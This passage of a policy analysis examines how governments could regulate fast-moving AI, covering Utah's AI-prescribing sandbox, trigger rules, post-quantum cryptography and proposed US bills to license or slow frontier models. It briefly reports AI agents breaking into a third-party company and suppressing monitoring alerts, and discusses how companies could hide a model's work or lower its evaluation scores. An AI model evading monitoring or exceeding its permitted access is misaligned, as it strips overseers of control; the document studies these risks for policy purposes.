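| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, plus audits after incidents |

A company must also meet performance thresholds to advance. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's AI must agree with doctors in more than 98% of cases in the first stage and 99% in the second. For pilots that start new treatments, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. The office describes a stricter early stage, in which two independent doctors approve each prescription, but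 looser later audits, which are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases.

A hundred cases are too few to apply a 95% standard reliably. An AI that agreed with doctors 90% of the time in the long run would still reach 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time. One with a true rate of exactly 95% would fall short about 38% of the time.

### What the renewal pilot has found

Doctronic's AI started with 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In the first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with it 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, as TechTarget also reported. The sample was small, and the data came from the company's own doctors.

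If the state measured agreement the same way in every pilot, 91% agreement would fail the standards for both Legion and Nolla. But two doctors can disagree about a renewal without either endangering the patient. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI generally erred on the side of caution.

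After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and doctors disagreed. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor still had to approve every renewal at that point, so the clean record is better evidence about the AI and a doctor working together than about the AI alone. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

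Utah has since tightened the terms. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could finish the first stage after 250 patients, little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

### What 500 clean cases can prove

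Suppose a share *p* of patients receive a seriously wrong prescription. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* patients in a row receive none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Patients with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
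| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After a first stage without errors, Nolla's AI could therefore still make a serious error with three in every hundred patients. After 500 cases without errors, the rate could still be six in a thousand. That may be acceptable for a cream that can irritate the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can stop the heart.

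A small pilot is likely to miss rare harms. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all among 500 patients, but if Nolla went on to treat 100,000 people, about ten would suffer it.

The formula also assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every serious error. If they caught only 70%, the true rate could still plausibly be about 0.85% after 500 cases in which they found none. A doctor who sees only what the patient told the AI will miss whatever the patient left out. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and the state's presentation to the board lists better use of records among the pilot's improvements.

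Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If there were no errors in those cases, the figure would fall to 0.03%, but only for patients who resemble the test cases.

### When the model changes

These calculations apply only if the system stays the same. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous system optimization", which includes using patients' outcomes to train the AI further. If a company changed its model after 300 cases without an error, only the next 200 would test the new version directly. By patient 500, the highest plausible error rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%. If the company replaced its model after every 100 patients, this evidence could never bring that rate below 3%.

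This is too strict for minor updates, because a new version will probably handle most cases as well as the old one. The company can also run old cases through the new model before any patient uses it. But developers can't always tell which updates are minor. Nolla needs written approval to change its proposal, and whether a new model counts as a change depends on how the proposal describes the system. Utah has suggested four possible long-term approaches, one of which is to monitor AI throughout its life, including for gradual changes in performance.

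A bad update could go unnoticed for weeks once doctors check only a sample. Suppose Nolla treats 200 new patients a week, doctors check 20 of them, and an update makes 2% of prescriptions seriously wrong. Each week's sample would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of that week's four bad prescriptions. Doctors would need about eight weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one, and by then 32 patients would have received a bad prescription. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner.

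Faster AI progress would make it harder to gather enough evidence. At 50 new patients a week, a company would need 60 weeks to collect the 3,000 error-free cases that rule out an error rate above one in a thousand. AI progress would not shorten the time skin takes to heal, and developers may replace the underlying model several times in those 60 weeks.

### Doctors object

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only afterward. It warned that automated refills bypass critical safeguards, according to Medical Economics (2026).

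The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also criticized the board for sending the letter without discussing it in a public meeting.

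The reply was convincing about the first stage, but the board worried mainly about what would happen once the AI could act without a doctor's approval. The state said the AI would first have to be shown to be safe. Doctors would then review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and later check a random sample. The AI would always have to pass complex cases to a doctor. But if it wrongly treated a case as routine, these reviews could catch the mistake only after the prescription had gone out. The board is advisory and could not stop the pilot, but it gained some influence through its new working group on AI, which now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

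*AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* quotes Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who called the pilot "a dangerous first step". Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk, but in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* she warned that one approval can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone first intended. She added that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI is responsible for its mistakes as a doctor would be. Utah addresses this by requiring a doctor's name on each prescription and either insurance or enough money to cover claims.

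Utah's program has grown quickly. By October the state had allowed three companies to renew prescriptions and two to assess and treat patients, and it had asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Fadul hopes to accept acne patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza.

### Would this work if AI changed unpredictably?

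The main advantage of permission in stages is that nobody has to forecast how good AI will become. A company that misses a target stays in its current stage, so missing evidence delays the AI. In the EU, by contrast, the protections were delayed because standards were missing. Utah's waiver also ends by default, so the state doesn't need a new law to restore the old rule.

Utah can also respond quickly. A company must report a severe injury or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and such an event automatically returns the pilot to full review by doctors. The state can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. This leverage may weaken as patients and clinics come to depend on the service, because canceling it would leave them looking for doctors, who are already in short supply.

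The design works best when harm is local, visible and reversible. If an acne cream causes a rash, the patient will notice and can stop using it. But widespread use of clindamycin on the skin can encourage resistant bacteria, so the treatment could slowly become less useful for everyone even if each prescription looked reasonable when reviewed on its own. If several companies built their products on the same model, one flaw could also appear in all their pilots at once, so their separate clean records would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

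The most capable AI models fit these conditions poorly. The July break-in harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI did not notice. A hundred uneventful tests would have revealed little about what 1,200 agents might do once they could communicate. A regulator also cannot withdraw permission for a model whose weights are already public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies this reasoning to medicine and is less willing to test uses whose harms would be large or hard to undo.

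A sandbox also needs an existing rule to suspend. Nolla accepted Utah's conditions because practicing medicine without a license is otherwise illegal. OpenAI needed no license to test its agents in July, so it would have gained nothing from a federal sandbox. To use this method on frontier AI, Congress would first have to forbid something that companies want to do.

Other governments are copying the idea, with different time limits. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandbox frameworks, and that Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one in 2025 with waivers of up to ten years. A waiver that long could outlast many generations of AI models, so evidence from its first year would be little help in judging the systems used at the end.

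## Rules and replacements prepared in advance

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that puts a rule or payment into effect without a new decision. For example, Utah decided before its prescribing pilots began that a severe injury would return a pilot to full review by doctors. Governments can also prepare replacements, such as a second technology that people can switch to if the one they rely on fails. Both let governments respond faster because they do the slow work in a calmer period, but somebody has to guess correctly what will go wrong.

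### Fifteen minutes without trading

US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors panicked about Covid-19.

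| Date in 2020 | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts gave traders time to read the news and reconsider their orders, and trading resumed normally each time. A working group from the exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. But they did not stop prices from falling. On March 16 the index ended the day one percentage point short of the drop that would have triggered the second halt. The panic ended only after the Federal Reserve and Congress stepped in.

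Exchanges can act this fast because they know the index from second to second and nobody disputes the number. An unnecessary halt also does little harm. Few measures of AI have these advantages. The closest match is OpenAI's automatic stop, which takes effect when its monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

The exchanges needed several attempts to set the right thresholds for trading halts. They first set them in points of the Dow, and in 1988 a fall of 250 points, or about 12%, was enough to halt trading. The exchanges later raised the thresholds, but by October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a 554-point fall closed the market early, even though it was only 7.2%. They then switched to percentage thresholds, which adjust automatically to share prices. The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations has the same weakness as the old point limits. A law could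 instead cover, for example, any model that scores within a set distance of the best one on an agreed test.

China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when its exchanges began halting trading after a 5% fall and closing for the day after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second one stopped them from selling. A trigger can therefore cause the event it was meant to contain if people can anticipate it and gain by acting first.

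### A ban if the regulator is late

Triggers can also put pressure on a slow regulator. In 1976 Congress gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the main rules on hazardous waste, and the agency took more than three and a half years. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it gave the EPA a series of deadlines for deciding how companies must treat each kind of waste before burying it. If the EPA missed the last deadline, in May 1990, a default known as a "hammer" would bar companies from putting any of the remaining listed wastes in the ground untreated.

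The EPA issued its main rules on time, the last of them on the day of the deadline. In the earlier rounds it did not finish standards for every waste, so a milder default applied to some wastes for a while. It also postponed some bans by up to two years because the country had too few treatment plants. In 1992 a federal court threw out parts of the last rule.

The hammer provisions imposed a total ban if the EPA's rule was late, so even a company that disliked regulation wanted the agency to finish. Without them, such a company could have benefited from the delay. The EU's abandoned conditional dates for high-risk AI let companies benefit from delay, because the obligations did not apply while standards were missing.

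In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) proposes the same device for AI: an expert agency would have firm deadlines, and default rules would take effect if it missed them. She also describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Even if the agencies met that deadline, the length of software tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in the meantime, at METR's latest growth rate.

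The default would be harder to write for AI than it was for solvents in 1984. Congress knew then that untreated solvents should not go into landfills, even if it did not know the best treatment. A comparable default for AI might forbid the release of any model more capable than today's best until the agency publishes its standards. Companies would want the agency to hurry, but with billions of dollars at stake, they would also have a strong incentive to lobby Congress for repeal. A default that only required outside testing would be weaker but less likely to be repealed.

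### A replacement for the internet's locks

In December 2026, AI companies and governments faced a threat to public-key cryptography, for which a replacement already existed. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets software check who signed a file. Its security depends on mathematical operations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

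In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the most common public-key methods. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

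On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a different problem with the old methods. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and are withholding how they found the weaknesses. They say the new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

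The official response had become public three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. Eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

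On December 3, NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

The government's response time is unknown because the companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries. But preparation clearly saved years. If NIST had started looking for replacements in December 2026 and taken as long as it did the first time, it would have published them in about 2034.

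### Having a replacement and installing it

A published standard protects people only once organizations use it. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST estimates adoption across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. It also cites an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that none of 24 major federal agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations. The gaps included missing inventories of where agencies use cryptography. In an earlier report, GAO said the federal strategy lacked proper milestones partly because no single body was in charge.

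A US executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to protect digital signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Two days after the order, the White House budget director told agencies how to carry it out (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

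Some of the pressure comes from deadlines that officials set long before the discovery. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA had chosen that date years before the warning, which happened to come 30 days before the deadline.

Delay matters even before anyone can carry out an attack, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. Information is at risk if

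*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the switch takes, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old method. If a ministry needs four years to switch and its files must stay secret for ten, it is safe only if nobody can break the old method for at least 14 years. A file sent in the last week before the switch still needs ten years of protection. If attackers need only six years, then nearly everything the ministry sends before it finishes will become readable too soon. No later emergency measure can take back the recordings.

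### Why this threat was easier to prepare for

Governments had about thirty years' warning that quantum computers could break existing encryption, and the remedy did not depend on knowing when that would happen. The new encryption methods do the same job as the old ones, so most people won't notice the change. A few large companies can install them through automatic updates, and the NCSC's technology chief told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. But nobody has a tested replacement for wages or income tax, as there was for the old encryption.

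Few people apart from criminals and intelligence agencies stood to lose from better encryption, so no large industry lobbied against it. The companies that found the weaknesses also needed a secure internet.

Some attacks on cryptography are also easy to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers the key. A government that receives a working attack doesn't have to trust the company that sent it. Subtle speedups are harder to check, and a claim that AI has displaced 2 million workers can't be tested this way.

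Luck also played a part, because NIST was preparing for quantum computers, not for AI that is good at mathematics. The replacements helped because they addressed the vulnerability itself, a heavy dependence on a few mathematical problems, and not just one way of exploiting it. In July, Green had written that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking), because the switch was already under way (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once.

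This exception is serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's AI significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method that nobody had deployed. On November 30 the company published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the three new standards. Otto reports that Anthropic expects no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in those two over the long run. NIST assessed that research and remained confident in the standards. The NSA's urgency still surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, because the new methods are all relatively young (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

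NIST had partly prepared for this as well. Its third standard does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a backup method based on different mathematics. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building systems whose cryptography can be changed quickly, because the field is moving faster than people are used to. This is better preparation for accelerating AI than any single replacement, because if AI breaks a method every few years, the time needed to replace it matters more than how strong it looked at the start.

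The secrecy also has drawbacks. Experts have been guessing which methods are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects several of these guesses, including the programmer Filippo Valsorda's inference that common 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organizations will rush the switch and take down important systems. He also cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at future findings. If that is right, the government had considerable leverage without a new law. But Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

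### Paying the unemployed without a vote

Several proposals would apply triggers to economic policy. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas sorted by how badly AI might disrupt work, with retraining grants for mild cases and new kinds of taxes for severe ones. In April 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed extra unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash payments that would start automatically when measures of AI displacement crossed preset levels and end when conditions improved.

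Neither company specified a number that a legislature could copy into a law. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, suggests watching four things for signs of human-level AI: research breakthroughs, new products, adoption across the economy, and financial markets. Officials could sensibly follow all four, but none is precise enough to trigger a payment. Korinek calls markets noisy and prone to booms and busts.

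Unemployment is the obvious alternative, and a rule for it already exists. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that payments should start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. The rule uses an average because the monthly figure comes from a survey and can move by one or two tenths of a point by chance.

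Suppose unemployment is steady at 4.0% until December, and AI then adds 0.3 points a month. Payments should start when the average reaches 4.5%.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 4.0% | 4.0% | early January |
| January | 4.3% | 4.1% | early February |
| February | 4.6% | 4.3% | early March |
| March | 4.9% | 4.6% | early April |
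| April | 5.2% | 4.9% | early May |

The monthly rate passes 4.5% in February, but the average doesn't pass it until March, so averaging adds a one-month delay. The government publishes the March figure in early April. If states then need a month to send the money, the first payments arrive in early May, about four months after the layoffs began.

Now suppose the increases accelerate, with 0.1 points in January, 0.2 in February, 0.4 in March, 0.8 in April and 1.6 in May. The average reaches 4.5% in April, and payments arrive in early June. By then the May rate is 7.1%, far above the level at which help was supposed to start. Averaging still delays payments by one month, but the rate rises 1.6 points in that month instead of 0.3. A legislature that expected acceleration could base payments on a single month's figure and accept some false alarms.

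Congress sometimes acts faster than an automatic trigger would. It passed large unemployment benefits on March 27, 2020, while Sahm's rule would have started payments only after the April figures came out on May 8. But in the 2008 recession, Congress extended benefits about six months after the downturn began. Triggers are most useful when a problem builds gradually and politicians disagree about whether it exists, as could easily happen with early AI displacement.

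### How the unemployment trigger could miss

The official unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Take a labor force of 170 million with 6.8 million unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. If AI displaces 2 million more people and they all keep looking, the rate rises to 5.2%. If they all stop looking, they leave the labor force and the rate barely changes. The job losses would start payments only in the first case. Cuts in hours or wages would not change the rate. Adding a second condition, such as a fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, would catch many of these cases.

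Data can also go missing. The United States did not conduct its October unemployment survey during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, so that month has no official unemployment rate. A law that uses a three-month average should therefore specify what happens when a month is missing.

Benefits triggered by rising unemployment can also stop while unemployment is still high. In some US states, extra weeks of unemployment benefits start when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 6.5% and also at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the two previous years. After two years of steady high unemployment, the second condition fails and the benefits stop. Congress loosened that condition in December 2010 for this reason. Sahm's rule would have the same problem after a year, because it also compares the present with the recent past. This comparison works for recessions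 because they end, but if AI raised unemployment to 9% and kept it there, the support would need a condition based on the unemployment level alone.

A trigger tied specifically to AI would encourage people to misreport why jobs were lost. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation or AI was a cause, and for at least most of the first year, no company ticked the box. A tax that depended on the answer would give companies another reason not to tick it, while benefits that depended on it would give workers and unions a reason to blame AI. It seems better to pay people who have lost their jobs whatever the cause, since they need the money either way. A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would also be hard to manipulate, because a single firm can do almost nothing to change that rate.

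### Laws that expire and promises to stop

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This eases the Collingridge dilemma, because a legislature can act early on weak evidence, knowing it will have to revisit the law. But the clause doesn't guarantee that the later decision will be a good one. Congress scheduled many of its 2017 tax cuts to expire after 2025 and then extended most of them. A law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025 as the government shut down, and Congress revived it weeks later.

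Sunset dates would also have to be short. If METR's latest rate held for five years, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 100,000. That isn't a reasonable forecast, but a five-year sunset assumes slower change. But renewing many laws every year would take time that legislators need for new problems. Sunsets work best for restrictions that were only precautions, because the damage is limited if Congress forgets to renew them.

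AI companies have written their own triggers, called if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, it will add certain safeguards or stop. Sixteen companies made such promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A year later, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A law could likewise treat an inconclusive test as a positive one.

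But companies can rewrite these commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, partly because competitors were not bound by anything similar. OpenAI did keep a similar commitment when it paused some training in August. Kornbluh considers the companies' self-regulation a failure. That is too harsh on the companies that did act, but a government gains no leverage from a promise that a company can change. Senator Kelly's plan would at least let someone other than the companies write the conditions.

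### Repeal, and harms that nobody listed

Legislatures can rewrite their promises too. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the health program for older Americans, if spending grew too fast. Between 2003 and 2014 it passed 17 laws to prevent the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Automatic increases in Social Security pensions, which began in 1975, are still in place. People defend or fight an automatic change depending on whether it pays them or costs them money. Automatic support for displaced workers would probably survive, then, but an automatic tax on AI companies would be at risk of being blocked just before it took effect. Putting both in one law, with the tax paying for the benefits, would give the tax some defenders.

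Even a trigger that is never repealed can fail if its designers left out a danger. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At the time, a market-wide trading halt required a 10% fall, so it never took effect, even though some shares briefly traded for a penny. Regulators added limits on the price moves of individual shares only after the crash.

A government facing a singularity-like transition should expect many sudden harms that it has not imagined. It can't write triggers for them in advance, but it can keep money, trained staff and emergency powers ready. It can also avoid depending on any single system that would take ten years to replace.

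## US bills to slow, license or stop AI development

A government can prepare so that it responds faster, and it can also slow AI development so that its usual response time is enough. At METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 1,000-fold during a 36-month response. A law that halved the speed of progress would reduce that growth to 32-fold, as would halving the response time. To hold growth to 2.8-fold, which a law might survive, progress would have to slow to about 15% of its current speed.

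### Five proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward five notable proposals to restrain the most capable AI models. None is law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Revised version of a July bill | Government can block dangerous models after outside evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced December 3 | Developers need approval before release |
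| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Off switch | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | House proposal | Government can shut down or restrict a risky model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Introduced in September | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development |

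*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the July version of the act with Lori Trahan. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

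The MONITOR Act is a licensing law that requires approval at release, so it would not have covered the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage in July. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, not only before release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

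Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports the idea. But like OpenAI's halt system, an off switch helps only after somebody has noticed the danger.

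A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

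That Congress convenes in January. Bills that the current one has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will have to start again.

### What would a growth limit measure?

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or in the inputs to development, such as computing power. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, companies would also "specify" the bounds, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject lax ones.

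Officials care about capability, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a rule let the time horizon of a company's best model double once a year. If the next model scored twice as high, but both scores were as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 and the errors were independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of about two-thirds to 12-fold growth. If a company ignored the rule and its models' time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 13 months to exceed the limit by more than the measurement error. By then the time horizon would have grown about 12-fold, while the rule allowed about twofold growth.

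Testing both models on the same tasks would cancel part of the error, but a company could still keep its score down, for example by giving evaluators a model without the software tools that its own researchers use. Legislators worry most about recursive self-improvement, and there is no agreed method for evaluating it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points this out in a critique of a different federal framework, which proposed that CAISI develop a method later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

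Inputs are easier to count, but limiting them would stop only part of the growth. If training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined effect is a 12-fold increase. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would add about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Freezing the size of training runs would reduce that to about seven points. Restricting computing power for experiments as well would reduce it further, because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms.

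A California bill introduced on December 7 contains more concrete versions of both kinds of limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe two mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27*. The first caps the share of its computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research. The cap applies only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

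A cap on the share of computing power spent on research can lose its effect as total computing power grows. If a company that now spends 60% of its computing power on research had to cut this to 25%, but its stock of chips doubled every year, its researchers would have as much computing power as before in about 15 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as also allowing speed limits on capabilities, with the government deciding how the limits change over time. Those limits would last longer but bring back the problem of measuring capability.

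### A waiting period between models

SB 27's second mechanism avoids much of that problem. It bars a company from using a frontier model to automate AI research for a set time after the company last changes the model's weights. During that time, the company may still test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety work. The period restarts with every change to the weights, so a company could not get around the rule by updating its model a little each day.

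According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has adopted a similar wait of 14 days, and its head, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many rounds of self-improvement would fit into a year if each new model had to wait before helping to build the next.

| Time to build the next model | Rounds a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
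|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 15 days | 24 | 13 | 3.5 |

A 14-day wait would hardly matter at a pace of two models a year, but a 90-day wait would have a large effect if AI began to build its successors in weeks. The rule would therefore become more restrictive as development accelerated, without anyone having to forecast the acceleration. It would also rule out the extreme case in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If each doubling needed a new model, and the first took 12 months and the second six, a minimum of three months per doubling would allow eight doublings in three years, or 256-fold growth. Without that minimum, growth would become infinite after two years.

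The table overstates the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. A company might also train fewer models and make each one a larger improvement. Still, a waiting period is probably the most practical growth limit available, since an inspector only has to determine when a model was finished and what the company used it for.

### How inspectors would find a breach

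A company could break any of these limits without releasing anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, made this point about an earlier Senate bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI argued that the government can't know what capabilities companies have internally unless they must disclose training and internal use.

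The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have three main ways to check on a company: testing unfinished models during training, comparing its records of computing jobs with what it had declared, and talking to staff.

The records would matter most for enforcing a limit on inputs. At a company with a million chips, a month-long training run that reached the EU's threshold would use about 1% of capacity, too little to stand out in an electricity bill. Inspectors would need a log of every large job and some way to check that nobody had labeled a training run as customer traffic. A permission system like OpenAI's Control Room might supply part of that log, but the company would still control it, and OpenAI's agents have already suppressed monitoring alerts.

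To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would look for work the new model did before the period ended, such as code it wrote or experiments it launched. This would be difficult if thousands of agents running on several models worked on the same project. A company could also hide its newest model's work by passing the output through an older one.

Employees might notice such tricks first, but reporting them can be risky. Hashim and Irwin reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that one of them believed it was because they had put safety first. In a September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called whistleblower protection important but did not include it in its minimum demands. A growth limit would depend on such protection more than most rules do, because the evidence would be inside the company.

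An evaluator who found that a model had passed the limit could have it locked away or deleted, but the researchers would still know how they made it.

### Eighteen months before the limit applies

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the growth limit could start on January 1, 2029. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months at METR's latest rate. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

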